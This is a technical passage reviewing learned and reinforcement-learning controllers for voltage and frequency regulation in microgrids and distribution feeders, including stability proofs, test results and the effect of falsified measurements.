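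### PowerNet

*PowerNet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives each generator in an isolated microgrid its own agent for secondary voltage control. Each agent sets the voltage reference that droop control and the faster loops follow.

Every 0.05 seconds, each agent reads nine local quantities: the voltage angle, the active and reactive power, and the currents and voltages at its output and at the bus it connects to. It also receives the hidden state of each neighbour's neural network from the previous step, a list of 64 numbers summarising what that neighbour has measured and received so far. The agent uses these inputs to update its own hidden state, which it sends to its neighbours at the next step. Information from a distant generator therefore travels one link per step.

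Training determines what the messages contain by adjusting the networks that produce and process them to raise the reward. PowerNet places neighbours' messages side by side, whereas two older methods add or average them and lose information. An eavesdropper would find the encoded messages harder to read than raw measurements. Chen and colleagues call them much more secure, which is true only in this sense. Encoding does not prove who sent a message, and an operator would find it harder to notice a false list of 64 numbers than a false voltage.

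The agent then chooses among ten voltage references, evenly spaced from 1.00 to 1.14 pu. The range extends above 1.00 pu because droop lowers the voltage under load, but it also allows serious errors. With a 5% voltage droop, an inverter with a reference of 1.14 pu would still hold its terminals at 1.09 pu at full reactive output, which is above the normal band.

The agent samples each action from the probabilities its policy assigns, so consecutive choices can differ sharply. PowerNet therefore averages each new choice with the previous one. In the smaller test microgrid, the two have equal weight, so a jump from 1.00 to 1.14 pu reaches 1.07 pu in the first step. The averaging smooths out noise but delays a persistent error by only a few tenths of a second.

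Each generator's reward is 0.05 − |1 − v| when the voltage v is between 0.95 and 1.05 pu and −|1 − v| outside that band, with a penalty of −10 below 0.8 or above 1.25 pu. The reward is based on voltage at the generators, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that voltage at other buses, where customers connect, may still leave the normal range.

If every agent were rewarded for the whole microgrid's voltage, it could hardly tell what its own action had contributed. If each received only its own reward, it would ignore the effect on its neighbours. PowerNet uses a spatial discount between these extremes. Agent i's reward is

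Σⱼ α^d(i,j) rⱼ,

where d(i,j) is the number of links between agents i and j. With α = 0.7, the value for 20 generators, a direct neighbour's reward counts for 70% and that of a generator five links away for 17%. With six tightly connected generators, α = 1 worked best, which means no discount at all.

Training took 10,000 episodes of 20 steps. Each episode covers one second, so training included nothing that takes longer to develop, and it covered less than three hours of grid time in total. The loads varied by up to 20% from their nominal values, with a further 5% variation at every step.

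Chen and colleagues compared PowerNet with six other multi-agent methods and with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the grid to calculate the best sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then calculates again. These are the average scores when loads varied by 25%:

| Controller | 6 generators | 20 generators |
|---|---|---|
| PowerNet | 0.236 | 0.740 |
| Best other learned method | 0.233 | 0.663 |
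| Agents that learn independently | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| MADDPG, a standard method with central critics | 0.220 | 0.438 |
| Model predictive control | 0.134 | 0.598 |

A generator can earn at most 0.05 per step. If the scores are totals over all generators, as their size suggests, perfect control would score 0.30 in the small microgrid and 1.00 in the large one. PowerNet's 0.740 would then mean an average deviation of at most 0.013 pu, against 0.020 pu for MPC. Both are well inside the band, so PowerNet's advantage over MPC is real but small in practice.

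With 20 generators, MPC beat two of the learned methods, and the best and worst learned methods were much further apart than PowerNet and MPC. With six generators, MPC came last, behind even the independent learners. Small microgrids are the easiest to model, so the MPC baseline may have had a poor model or poor tuning.

The case for PowerNet is stronger on speed. Its calculations for 20 generators took 16.8 milliseconds, while MPC took about 19 times as long, or roughly 320 milliseconds, which is too slow for a controller that has to act every 50 milliseconds. A single agent that controlled all the generators took 5.25 hours to train on six generators, compared with 0.9 hours for PowerNet, and failed to converge on 20.

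PowerNet still outperformed the other learned methods with 40 generators. When Chen and colleagues removed or added a generator, the agents had to train again, but they adapted faster from their existing weights than from scratch. The paper contains no proof of stability, and the researchers left safety guarantees to future work.

### A network-aware successor

PowerNet needs working communication links during operation. *A Scalable Network-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Decentralized Inverter-based Voltage Control* (Xu, Zheng and Qu, 2023) describes agents that exchange information with their neighbours only during training. In operation, they set the same kind of voltage reference as PowerNet's agents, every 0.025 seconds, from local measurements alone.

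Xu and colleagues' main change is to limit each critic's input to data from its own generator and that generator's direct neighbours. With 114 generators, a critic that receives every agent's observations and actions has 1,140 inputs, most of which have almost no bearing on its own generator. The limit cuts this to 54 on average. To keep agents from benefiting their own generators at the expense of others, each actor is trained with its neighbours' critics as well as its own.

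The paper justifies this with a theorem. If no reward exceeds r̄, ignoring everything more than κ links away changes a critic's estimate by at most

γ^(κ+1) r̄ / (1 − γ).

The bound shrinks as κ grows, but very slowly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, the value PowerNet used, and κ = 1, it equals 98% of the largest total reward an agent could collect. Reducing it to 50% would take a κ of nearly 70 links. At such settings the theorem guarantees almost nothing, so the method has to be judged by its test results.

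Controllers trained with local critics earned about the same reward as those trained with central critics on networks of 6 and 54 generators. With 84 and 114 generators, they earned more, and voltages left the 5% band less often. Looking two links away improved the result further at 114 generators, but looking three links away made it worse because the inputs had again grown too large. Both kinds of learned controller kept voltages much steadier than the usual secondary control method, proportional-integral (PI) control, which corrects in proportion to the deviation and to its accumulated sum. However, the paper does not describe how its PI controllers were tuned.

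Both systems act much faster than ordinary secondary control, with steps of 0.025 and 0.05 seconds. Engineers normally make each control layer slower than the one below, so that they can treat the lower layer as already settled. The measurement filters in droop control can be slower than these agents' steps, so an agent may change the reference before droop has responded to the last change. Engineers then have to analyse the two layers as one system.

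### Community batteries, 2026

In *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination*, Huang, Yang and Wang (2026) trained a single, slower-acting central agent for a distribution feeder with many rooftop solar panels and electric cars. Every five minutes, it sets the active and reactive power of shared batteries, the reactive power of solar inverters and how much solar output to curtail. Local volt-var control handles anything faster.

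Training also adjusts the agent's penalty for voltage violations instead of keeping it fixed. One critic estimates operating cost, and three others estimate the size of voltage violations, their number, and the overloading of lines. Each of these three quantities has a limit. Training raises the weight on a quantity while it exceeds its limit and lowers the weight once it falls below. The limits apply to averages, and Huang and colleagues state that meeting them does not guarantee that every action is safe.

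On a 33-bus feeder with four batteries, the new method reduced the size of voltage violations by 80.5% compared with proximal policy optimisation and lowered the daily cost from 1,425 to 1,382 Australian dollars. Violations still occurred in 0.37% of the readings, or about 35 a day across 33 buses and 288 intervals. On a 69-bus feeder with nine batteries, violations were 67.5% smaller but the cost was 3% higher.

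Huang and colleagues compared their method with seven other learned methods. They excluded optimisation as out of scope and did not test droop as an alternative. Their results therefore show which of these methods works best on the feeders they studied, but not whether those feeders need learned control.

### Is learning worth it?

One of the three main reasons researchers give for trying learned control is that utilities often lack an accurate model of their feeders. According to She and colleagues, some parameters are unavailable, others are wrong, and customers' behaviour is hard to model.

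Solar output also changes quickly, and Xu and colleagues argue that traditional capacitors and voltage regulators may not keep up. Inverters can keep up if they receive control signals in time.

Optimisation is difficult because the equations that link power and voltage contain squared terms, so a solver can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. Simplified versions exist, but Fan and colleagues say that converting a utility's model into one takes tremendous effort. Switches and taps add to the difficulty by multiplying the number of possible settings. Even PowerGym's 13-bus network, with two capacitors, three regulators of 33 positions and a battery with 33 power levels, has 4.7 million possible settings each hour, and the largest network has more than 10³⁶. A solver does not have to try them all, but the difficulty grows quickly with size. A trained policy has done most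 of its calculation in advance, and Huang and colleagues' agent needs only about a millisecond to choose an action.

Poor grid models are a weaker reason to use learned control than they seem. According to *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025), most learned voltage control still relies on centralised training and power-flow models. An agent trained in a simulator learns the simulator's errors. Engineers can make it more tolerant of these errors by training it on varied versions of the model, but the agent may need retraining if a line changes, whereas an optimiser needs only a corrected model. Masoumi and Korkali list the large number of simulated interactions needed for training among the approach's main drawbacks.

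Speed does not always matter. Huang and colleagues' agent acts every five minutes, so an optimiser would have that long to find an answer. Their solar data were interpolated linearly between half-hourly readings, so their tests omit the rapid changes in solar output that passing clouds cause.

Droop control can perform as well as a learned agent. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) compared the two at a charging hub where electric cars can feed power back into the grid. The droop controller used fixed volt-var and volt-watt curves. The table shows the number of hours in which the feeder's mean voltage was below 0.95 pu.

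| Case | No control | Learned agent | Droop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild loading | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Mild loading, with limits on the cars' batteries | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| Heavy loading | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Under heavy loading, the lowest hourly voltage was 0.812 pu with the agent and 0.821 pu with droop. The hub probably did not have enough power to raise the voltage into the normal range under any control algorithm.

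Learning also has the least to offer at a single hub, because there is nothing to coordinate. Suppose that an inverter at the end of a street is already at its limit and the voltage there is 0.935 pu. A second inverter, halfway along the street, measures 0.985 pu. Under the example volt-var curve it supplies no reactive power, because its own voltage is fine. If the shared part of the line has a reactance of 0.05 pu, then 0.4 pu of reactive power from the second inverter would raise both voltages by 0.02 pu, to 0.955 and 1.005 pu, and correct the low voltage at the end of the street. Fixed curves that rely on local voltage would not do this. Learned agents could find this solution, as could an optimiser with a reasonable model.

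She and colleagues advise against replacing a simple controller that already performs well, and consider it unrealistic for now to let a learned agent run a whole microgrid. An agent can instead leave the existing controller in place and tune it or add a correction to its output. However, most of the microgrid studies they reviewed tried to replace the controller.

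## Learned voltage control with a stability guarantee

An agent can earn a high average reward and still make the voltage unstable. Suppose it removes any deviation of up to 0.04 pu in a single step but overcorrects larger ones, so that each step leaves the voltage 1.5 times as far from nominal, on the opposite side. If no training run starts more than 0.04 pu from nominal, no other agent can score higher. If a disturbance then moves the voltage by 0.05 pu, the deviation grows to 0.075 pu, then to 0.11 pu, and keeps growing until the inverter reaches its limits or trips. Training on larger disturbances would expose this flaw, but simulations cannot cover every combination of voltages on a feeder with dozens of inverters.

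In *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2021) trained a neural network without any stability requirement, and it produced large voltage oscillations on a simulated 33-bus feeder. To prevent this, they restricted training to policies for which they could prove that the voltage settles.

### The linearised feeder model

The proof needs a simple model of the feeder. Over a period so short that loads and solar output barely change, the voltage at an inverter is approximately

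v = Xq + c,

where q is the inverter's reactive power, X is the reactance between the inverter and the substation, and c is the voltage that would exist without the inverter's reactive power. This is the earlier formula for the voltage at the end of a line, with the effect of active power moved into the constant. In this model the voltage follows reactive power at once. Frequency responds gradually, so it needs a different proof.

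At each step the controller measures the voltage and adjusts its reactive power:

q(t+1) = q(t) − u(v(t)).

The function u is the policy. When the voltage is too high, u is positive and the inverter supplies less reactive power or absorbs more. Engineers call this an incremental rule because u is a change to the present reactive power. The rule keeps adjusting the reactive power until the voltage deviation is zero or the inverter reaches its limit. A volt-var curve instead sets the reactive power itself and, like droop, leaves some deviation.

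The simplest policy is a fixed gain k times the deviation e = v − 1. Substituting it into the model gives

e(t+1) = e(t) − Xk e(t) = (1 − Xk) e(t),

so every step multiplies the deviation by the same number. With X = 0.1 and an initial deviation of 0.04 pu:

| Gain k | Multiplier | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 15 | −0.5 | −0.020 | 0.010 | −0.005 |
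| 25 | −1.5 | −0.060 | 0.090 | −0.135 |

The deviation shrinks whenever the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which means the gain must be between 0 and 2/X. Here 2/X is 20, so a gain of 15 overshoots but converges, while a gain of 25 diverges.

### Several inverters on one feeder

With several inverters, v, q and c become lists with one entry per bus, and X becomes a matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in voltage at bus i for each unit of reactive power at bus j. On a feeder without loops, this equals the reactance of the lines that the two buses share on their way to the substation. For example, if a street has one inverter halfway along and another at the end, and each half of the line has a reactance of 0.05 pu, the row for the middle inverter is (0.05, 0.05) and the row for the end inverter is (0.05, 0.10).

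Alone, the middle inverter could use a gain of up to 40 and the end inverter a gain of up to 20. If both use a gain of 18, however, the voltages diverge, because two inverters that push in the same direction move the voltage further than either would alone. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix, λmax(X), measures the feeder's strongest response to any such joint push. For equal gains, the condition becomes

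0 < k < 2/λmax(X).

For the street, λmax(X) is 0.131, so the limit is 15.3. At a gain of 18, each step multiplies the most sensitive pattern of deviations by 1 − 18 × 0.131, or −1.36.

One limit for all inverters is stricter than it has to be, because inverters close to the substation can tolerate a higher gain. Cui and colleagues therefore give each inverter i its own limit kᵢ. The limits are safe together if

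zᵀ (2X⁻¹ − K) z > 0 for every non-zero list of numbers z,

where K is the matrix with the limits on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Among all the limits that satisfy this, the method picks those with the largest product, with optional weights for important buses. On the example street the result is 23.4 for the middle inverter and 11.7 for the end one. Their product is 18% larger than with equal limits, which gives training that much more room to search.

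### Lyapunov functions and monotone controllers

A neural network's response is a curve, so its gain varies with the voltage. With a Lyapunov function, one can still prove stability without simulating the paths the system could take. The function assigns a number to every state of the system, zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If the controller reduces this number at every step, the system must end up at the equilibrium.

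For a single inverter, e² is enough. A gain of 15 cuts it to a quarter at each step, while a gain of 25 multiplies it by 2.25. For a whole feeder, researchers use

D = eᵀ X⁻¹ e.

The unweighted sum of squared deviations would be a poor choice, because with unequal gains it can increase during a step even while the voltages are settling.

The theorem of Cui and colleagues sets three conditions for each inverter's policy. Its output must be zero at the reference voltage, it must rise steadily with the voltage, and its slope must always stay below kᵢ. A policy that broke the first condition would keep changing the reactive power even at the reference voltage. One whose output fell as the voltage rose through the reference would enlarge small deviations, and one with too steep a slope would overshoot, as in the gain example. The second condition makes the controller monotone, so its corrective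 response never weakens as the deviation grows. If all the inverters meet the three conditions, voltages that start near the reference converge to it exponentially, which means that in the long run the deviation shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step.

### Building the conditions into the network

The usual way to discourage oscillation is to subtract a penalty from the reward. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that penalties encourage an agent to respect a constraint but cannot guarantee that it will, whereas methods based on Lyapunov functions can. Cui and colleagues achieve the guarantee by choosing a network that satisfies the three conditions whatever its weights are.

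Each inverter has a neural network with one layer of rectified linear units. Each unit outputs zero until the voltage deviation passes a threshold, and then its output rises linearly. The network adds up the weighted outputs, so its response consists of straight segments. The slope of each segment is the sum of the weights of the units active there.

For example, a policy might have three units with thresholds at deviations of 0, 0.02 and 0.04 pu and weights of 5, 7 and −4. The slopes of its three segments are then 5, 12 and 8. If the limit kᵢ is 15, every slope is between 0 and the limit, so the policy qualifies for the stability guarantee. At a deviation of 0.05 pu, it reduces the reactive power by 0.42 pu. If a training update changed the last weight to −14, the last slope would become −2, and the method would reduce the size of that weight until the slope was positive again. A mirrored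 set of units covers voltages below the reference.

Stability therefore does not depend on how well the training went. If an engineer stops training halfway, the policy may be slow or wasteful, but it still satisfies the theorem's conditions. One drawback of the restriction is that it also rules out some stable policies.

### The 2021 tests

Cui and colleagues trained one agent per controlled bus with REINFORCE, an algorithm without a critic that tries many slightly randomized actions and makes those from lower-cost runs more likely. Each agent learned only from its own voltages and costs, although its actions also affected its neighbours' voltages. The cost was the sum of all absolute voltage deviations plus 0.01 times the sum of all absolute control actions. Training converged even though all the agents were learning at once.

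The table shows the average cost on test runs with random starting voltages.

| Controller | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Fixed gains, chosen by the same training algorithm | 0.44 |
| Monotone networks with one common slope limit | 0.38 |
| Monotone networks with individual slope limits | 0.36 |

The best networks reduced the objective function by 18% compared with fixed gains. Three quarters of that reduction came from allowing a curved response, and the rest from the individual limits. These results come from one simulated feeder and depend on an objective function that splits into one part per bus. Line losses do not split this way because they depend on several inverters at once, so agents that train without exchanging data cannot learn to minimise them.

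### Keeping within the inverter's power limits

The 2021 method limits how much the reactive power changes in one step, but its theorem does not account for the limit on the total. Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation*, solved this with a different rule:

q(t+1) = q(t) + ε (φ(v(t)) − q(t)).

Here φ is a learned volt-var curve, and at each step the inverter moves its reactive power a fraction ε of the way towards the curve's value. The curve must never rise with voltage and must stay within the inverter's reactive power range. The new reactive power lies between the current value and the curve's value, which are both within that range, so the inverter can always deliver it.

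The rule can stabilise even a steep curve. An earlier example had a volt-var curve with a slope of 22 on a line with X = 0.1. If the inverter jumps straight to the curve, so that ε = 1, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by −2.2. With ε = 0.1 the multiplier is 1 − 0.1 × 3.2, or 0.68, and the voltage settles. In general, the 2022 paper guarantees convergence from any starting point in the linear model if

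ε < 2/(‖X‖L + 1)²,

where L is the steepest slope of any inverter's curve and ‖X‖ equals λmax(X). (The limit is also never more than 1.) In a test on a 37-bus feeder with five solar inverters, the formula gave a limit of 0.369. The reactive power converged with ε = 0.1 and failed to converge with ε = 1.

Yuan and colleagues solved an optimisation problem for many combinations of load and sunshine and fitted each inverter's curve to the solutions, rather than using reinforcement learning. With equal weight on voltage deviations and power losses, the learned curves gave an objective value 6% above the optimum, compared with 28% for a standard droop curve and 96% without control. When the objective included only voltage deviations, the learned curves were 64% above the optimum and the droop curve 200%. One reason for the gap is partial observation, since the same local voltage can require different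 amounts of reactive power in different cases.

### What communication adds

Inverters that exchange measurements can tell such cases apart. The difficulty is to keep the stability proof when each controller depends on several voltages and some links may be missing. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, found a condition that works for any set of links. Earlier proofs required each inverter's output to fall, or at least not rise, when its own voltage rises. The new condition, collective monotonicity, applies only to the sum over all inverters:

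Σᵢ (φᵢ(v) − φᵢ(v′)) (vᵢ − v′ᵢ) ≤ 0 for any two sets of voltages v and v′.

One inverter's term can be positive as long as the others compensate.

The example street shows what this permits. Let e₁ be the deviation at the middle inverter and e₂ the deviation at the end, and let the controllers aim for

φ₁ = −4e₁ − 4e₂ and φ₂ = −4e₁ − 12e₂.

If the middle inverter measures 0.985 pu and the end inverter reports 0.935 pu, the middle inverter aims to supply 0.32 pu of reactive power. Without the second term, it would supply 0.06 pu and leave most of its capacity unused. If the voltage in the middle then rises by 0.01 pu while the voltage at the end falls by 0.03 pu, the middle inverter raises its output by 0.08 pu. A purely local monotone rule forbids this increase because the inverter's own voltage went up. The middle inverter's term in the sum is +0.0008. The end inverter raises its output by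 0.32 pu, so its term is −0.0096 and the total is negative.

To build controllers that always meet the condition, the method groups inverters that can all communicate with one another. For each group, a neural network computes a single convex (bowl-shaped) function of the group's voltages. Each inverter's output is minus the slope of this function with respect to its own voltage, summed over all the groups it belongs to. The slopes of a convex function always satisfy the required inequality. An inverter with no communication links forms a group of one and follows a monotone curve.

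The proof uses the Lyapunov function D, measured from the equilibrium. After one step,

D(t+1) = (1 − ε)² D(t) + 2ε(1 − ε) M(t) + ε² S(t).

M is the sum in the collective condition, with the equilibrium voltages as the second set, so it is never positive. S measures how strongly the inverters respond and is the only term that can increase D. Because S has a factor of ε², D decreases at every step if ε is small enough.

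Yuan and colleagues tested the method on a model of the campus microgrid of the University of California, San Diego, with 49 buses and 13 controllable solar plants. They again trained the networks to imitate optimal solutions, using data from 22 days in February 2020, and tested them on 29 February. The objective function combines voltage deviations and power losses over the day.

| Communication | Total cost |
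|---|---|
| No control | 2.376 |
| None, each inverter uses its own voltage | 0.772 |
| Five separate groups | 0.758 |
| Two large overlapping groups | 0.721 |
| Every controlled inverter linked to all others | 0.699 |
| Optimal solution with full information | 0.456 |

Compared with local control, full communication reduced the cost by 9%, while a few links reduced it by only 2%. The local networks already achieved most of the improvement over no control. Even with every link, the networks remained far from the optimum. They received no measurements from the buses without a controlled plant, and the monotonicity condition excluded some of the best responses.

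### Where the assumptions can fail

The true relationship between power and voltage is nonlinear, so, as Yuan and colleagues note, global stability in the linear model implies only local stability on the real feeder. Voltages that start close enough to the equilibrium will converge, but the proof does not establish how close they must start. The controllers still performed well in their tests on the San Diego model with the full nonlinear equations. The analysis also leaves out the inverter's internal control loops and assumes that load and sunshine stay constant until the voltage has settled.

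An error in X is more dangerous. A gain of 15 chosen for X = 0.1 is safe only if the true value is below 0.133. Cui and colleagues assume that the utility knows X and point out that it can estimate the matrix from smart meter data. The estimate becomes outdated when an operator switches part of the feeder to another supply route. If the new route has twice the reactance, a gain of 15 multiplies the deviation by −2 at each step, while a gain of 8 multiplies it by −0.6 and still converges. *Online learning for robust voltage control under uncertain grid topology* (2023) is one paper that addresses this problem directly.

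Another response is to let each inverter relearn its gain while it operates. *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (Dong and Cui, 2026) proves that an inverter can do this using only its own voltage readings and still improve the voltage of the whole feeder. The proof relies on the symmetry of X, which means that reactive power at bus i affects the voltage at bus j exactly as much as reactive power at bus j affects the voltage at bus i. In the shortest version of the method, the inverter multiplies two successive voltage deviations. If they have the same sign, the correction was too weak and the inverter raises its gain. If the signs differ, the correction overshot and the inverter lowers its gain. A small penalty discourages high gains in both cases.

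On a 33-bus feeder, with the nonlinear equations and 30 days of data, voltages were outside the 5% band for 20.8 minutes a day with fixed gains and 0.9 minutes with relearned gains. The inverters can calculate their adjustments without X, but the stability proof requires every permitted gain to satisfy the condition that involves X, so whoever sets the permitted range needs at least an upper estimate of the reactance.

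Delay also reduces the safe range. If each correction relies on a reading that is one step old, the deviation follows

e(t+1) = e(t) − Xk e(t−1),

which settles only if Xk is below 1. The limit on the gain falls from 20 to 10, so a gain of 15 now diverges. With a delay of two steps, the limit is about 6. *Real-time Decentralized and Robust Voltage Control in Distribution Networks* (2016) includes such delays explicitly in its convergence analysis. The 2025 paper treats delay as one of several bounded errors, which is less convincing, because the error from a late reading grows with the speed at which the controller itself moves the voltage.

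The power limits cause two further problems. First, the voltage can be stable but outside the normal band. If the voltage without control is 0.90 pu and the inverter can supply 0.44 pu at X = 0.1, the voltage settles at 0.944 pu, which is too low. Second, local rules can leave available reactive power unused, as on the example street. In the main test of the 2022 paper, the learned curves kept voltages within the desired range, but the method does not guarantee this. When the objective included only power losses, the lowest voltage fell slightly below the limit.

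The collective condition can also fail when an inverter reaches its limit. In the street example, the end inverter's response compensated for the middle one's. If the end inverter is at its limit, its output stops changing, so its term in the sum becomes zero and the total turns positive. The street remains stable, since extra reactive power from the middle inverter still raises both voltages, but the proof no longer applies. Yuan and colleagues add the limits in their tests and acknowledge that the theory does not account for them.

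### When a measurement is false

A stability theorem guarantees that the controller will bring the measured voltage to the reference. If the measurement is false, the real voltage ends up somewhere else. For example, if the true voltage is 1.00 pu and an attacker adds 0.05 pu to every reading of a single inverter, the inverter responds as if the voltage were too high. With an incremental rule, it keeps lowering the voltage until the reading returns to 1.00 pu, at which point the real voltage is 0.95 pu. Every gain within the stable range leads to this same end point, though a gain of 15 first overshoots to 0.925 pu after one step.

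A curve-following rule limits the damage because it corrects only part of the deviation. With X = 0.1 and a volt-var curve slope of 7.3, the same false 0.05 pu moves the real voltage by about 0.02 pu on the sloping part of the curve. The drawback is that such a curve also leaves some deviation uncorrected in normal operation.

On the two-inverter street, a false reading also wastes capacity. If the attacker adds 0.05 pu to the end inverter's reading, that inverter absorbs increasing amounts of reactive power. The middle inverter, whose reading is correct, supplies more to hold its own voltage. They settle when the end inverter absorbs 1 pu and the middle one supplies 1 pu, if their ratings allow it. The voltage at the end of the street is then 0.95 pu, but an operator sees 1.00 pu from both inverters. The voltages have converged as the theorem predicts, but the inverters are working against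 each other at full power and have no capacity left to respond to a real disturbance.

The proofs do limit what false data can achieve. The 2025 paper shows that its controllers have input-to-state stability, which means that bounded errors lead to bounded deviations, and larger errors permit larger deviations. Dong and Cui derive a similar bound for disturbances from changing loads. Applied to an attacker who can falsify a reading by at most b and can change the false value at every step, the one-inverter model gives a largest lasting deviation of

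Xk b / (1 − |1 − Xk|).

If Xk is 1 or less, this equals b. With a gain of 15 and X = 0.1, it is 3b, so an attacker who alternates the false data between +0.05 and −0.05 pu can swing the real voltage by 0.15 pu in each direction. Keeping the gain below half its stability limit therefore prevents the controller from amplifying false data, but makes the response slower if the true X is smaller than expected. The bound is useful only if something limits b, such as a check that rejects implausible readings.

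Tests with random noise are a poor measure of this risk. In the San Diego tests, 1% noise in the voltage measurements raised the cost by at most 0.4%. Random errors largely cancel out over successive steps, but an attacker can choose errors that all point the same way.

Communication and online learning give false data more ways to spread. With purely local rules, a false reading directly changes the commands of one inverter, and the others react only to the real voltages that result. In the example with shared measurements, a false 0.05 pu at the end of the street also lowers the middle inverter's target by 0.2 pu. With Dong and Cui's method, an attacker who controls the readings can make successive deviations appear to have the same sign, which drives the gain to the top of its permitted range. The stability proof still holds if that range was correct, but proving that the voltage stays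 safe requires including the attacker in the model.

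## Learned frequency control with a stability guarantee

Unlike voltage in the linear feeder model, frequency changes only as fast as heavy rotors speed up or slow down, so a stability proof for frequency control has to account for that motion over time.

### The swing equation

The swing equation describes the motion. For a grid whose generators all turn in step,

M dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω).

Here ω is the deviation of the frequency from its nominal value and p is the power imbalance, generation minus load, both in per unit. M is the inertia in seconds, equal to twice the stored energy divided by the rated power. D is the damping, which comes largely from motors that draw less power as they slow down. The inverters reduce their output by u(ω), which is positive when the frequency is high and negative when it is low, so that they supply more power at low frequency.

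Suppose the grid loses 0.1 pu of generation, the damping is 1 and the inverters respond linearly with a gain of 19, which is a droop of about 5%. Once the frequency has settled, dω/dt is zero, so

−0.1 = (1 + 19) ω, which gives ω = −0.005 pu.

On a 60 Hz system this is 0.3 Hz, so the frequency settles at 59.7 Hz. The inverters supply 0.095 pu of the missing power, and the load draws 0.005 pu less. Without the inverters, the same loss would lower the frequency to 54 Hz. For the generator fleet in the first inertia example, M is about 8 seconds, so the frequency starts to fall at 0.75 Hz per second and completes over 90% of the drop to 59.7 Hz in the first second.

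A single frequency for the whole grid is a simplification. *Challenges and opportunities of inertia estimation and forecasting in low-inertia power systems* (2020) describes it as a theoretical average, weighted by inertia, that nobody can measure directly. In a more detailed model, each bus i has its own equation:

Mᵢ dωᵢ/dt = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ).

The last term is the power that flows to neighbouring buses. It follows the same sine law as the output of a grid-forming inverter, where θ is the voltage angle at each bus and Bᵢⱼ is the strength of the line.

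### What a curved response can improve

In the one-bus example, the frequency falls smoothly to 59.7 Hz. On a real grid it usually drops further and then partly recovers, because the turbines of conventional plants take seconds to respond. The lowest point, called the nadir, determines whether relays start to disconnect customers.

A linear response has only one adjustable number, its slope. If the slope is steep enough to hold the frequency after a large loss, it also makes batteries react strongly to every brief fluctuation. A curve can react less to small deviations, for example with a slope of 5 for the first 0.12 Hz and about 28 beyond that. After the 0.1 pu loss, the frequency settles at 59.7 Hz with either response, but in a brief dip of 0.06 Hz, batteries supply 0.005 pu of power with the curve and 0.019 pu with the straight line. However, the curve supplies less power early in a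 large fall, which lowers the nadir. A curve that is steep near the nominal frequency and flatter further out has the opposite effect.

Changing the curve's shape saves little power during a lasting imbalance. In the example, the inverters have to supply 0.095 pu at 59.7 Hz, whatever the curve looks like elsewhere. The savings have to come from brief deviations and the first seconds after a loss.

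A learning algorithm can account for the inverter's power limit while it shapes the response curve, instead of tuning a linear response first and cutting it off at the limit afterwards.

### A proof based on energy

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, looked for the best such curve among those that keep the grid stable. Primary control is the immediate local response, the job that droop does. (Cui and Zhang later applied the same idea to voltage, in the work on monotone controllers described earlier.)

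Their Lyapunov function resembles the energy of heavy masses joined by springs. The rotors are the masses, and a difference in angle between two buses stretches the spring between them:

V = ½ Σᵢ Mᵢ (ωᵢ − ω*)² + W(θ) + a small mixed term.

The first part is the kinetic energy of each bus's deviation from the final frequency ω*, and W is the potential energy in the angles. Without the mixed term, V would briefly stop falling when every bus is at ω* but the angles are still displaced, like a pendulum at the end of its swing.

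For a single bus, only the kinetic part remains. Its rate of change is (ω − ω*)(p − Dω − u(ω)), and because p = Dω* + u(ω*) in the steady state, this becomes

dV/dt = −D(ω − ω*)² − (ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*)).

If u rises with frequency, the two brackets in the last product always have the same sign. When the frequency is above its final value, the inverters put in less power than their final output, which slows the rotors, and when it is below, they put in more. In both cases, the response removes energy from the motion.

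A response that weakens as the frequency falls further can create a tipping point. Suppose an agent uses the gain of 19 down to 59.4 Hz, where it supplies 0.19 pu, but then reduces its output to save its battery, supplying 0.08 pu at 58.8 Hz and even less below that. After the 0.1 pu loss, the frequency still settles at 59.7 Hz. But if a second, brief disturbance pushes it below 58.8 Hz, the agent's support and the damping together no longer cover the missing power, and the frequency keeps falling towards 54 Hz.

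The theorem requires only that each inverter's response rises with its local frequency. It doesn't require the true values of inertia, damping or line strengths, whereas the voltage proofs need at least an estimate of the reactance matrix. If an operator switches a line, the learned curves may no longer be optimal, but they still keep the grid stable in the model.

Cui and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the frequencies converge whenever the angles between connected buses start less than 90 degrees apart. If two generators start at very different speeds, the angle between them can pass 90 degrees before the damping slows them down, and the energy argument does not hold past that angle.

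The network has the same structure as in the voltage method, except that the trainable parameters are the slopes of the segments themselves, which the method keeps nonnegative. Two more units keep the output within the inverter's power limits. Cui and colleagues prove that, with enough units, such a network can approximate any bounded monotone curve with a limited slope as closely as desired, so the structure excludes little beyond the responses the theorem already rules out.

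### Training through the model

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms treat the grid as a black box and learn from the rewards it returns. Cui and colleagues instead built the swing equations into a recurrent neural network, which passes its state from one step to the next. The state consists of all angles and frequencies, and each step covers 0.01 seconds. Because every step is a known formula, the algorithm can calculate exactly how a small change in each slope affects the cost of a whole run, and adjust all the slopes accordingly.

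Training minimized the sum of the largest frequency deviation at each bus and 0.01 times the average squared control action. Each update used 800 two-second simulations with random starting angles and frequencies. Training took 18 minutes, compared with 70 minutes for the same monotone networks trained with REINFORCE, the black-box algorithm from the voltage tests.

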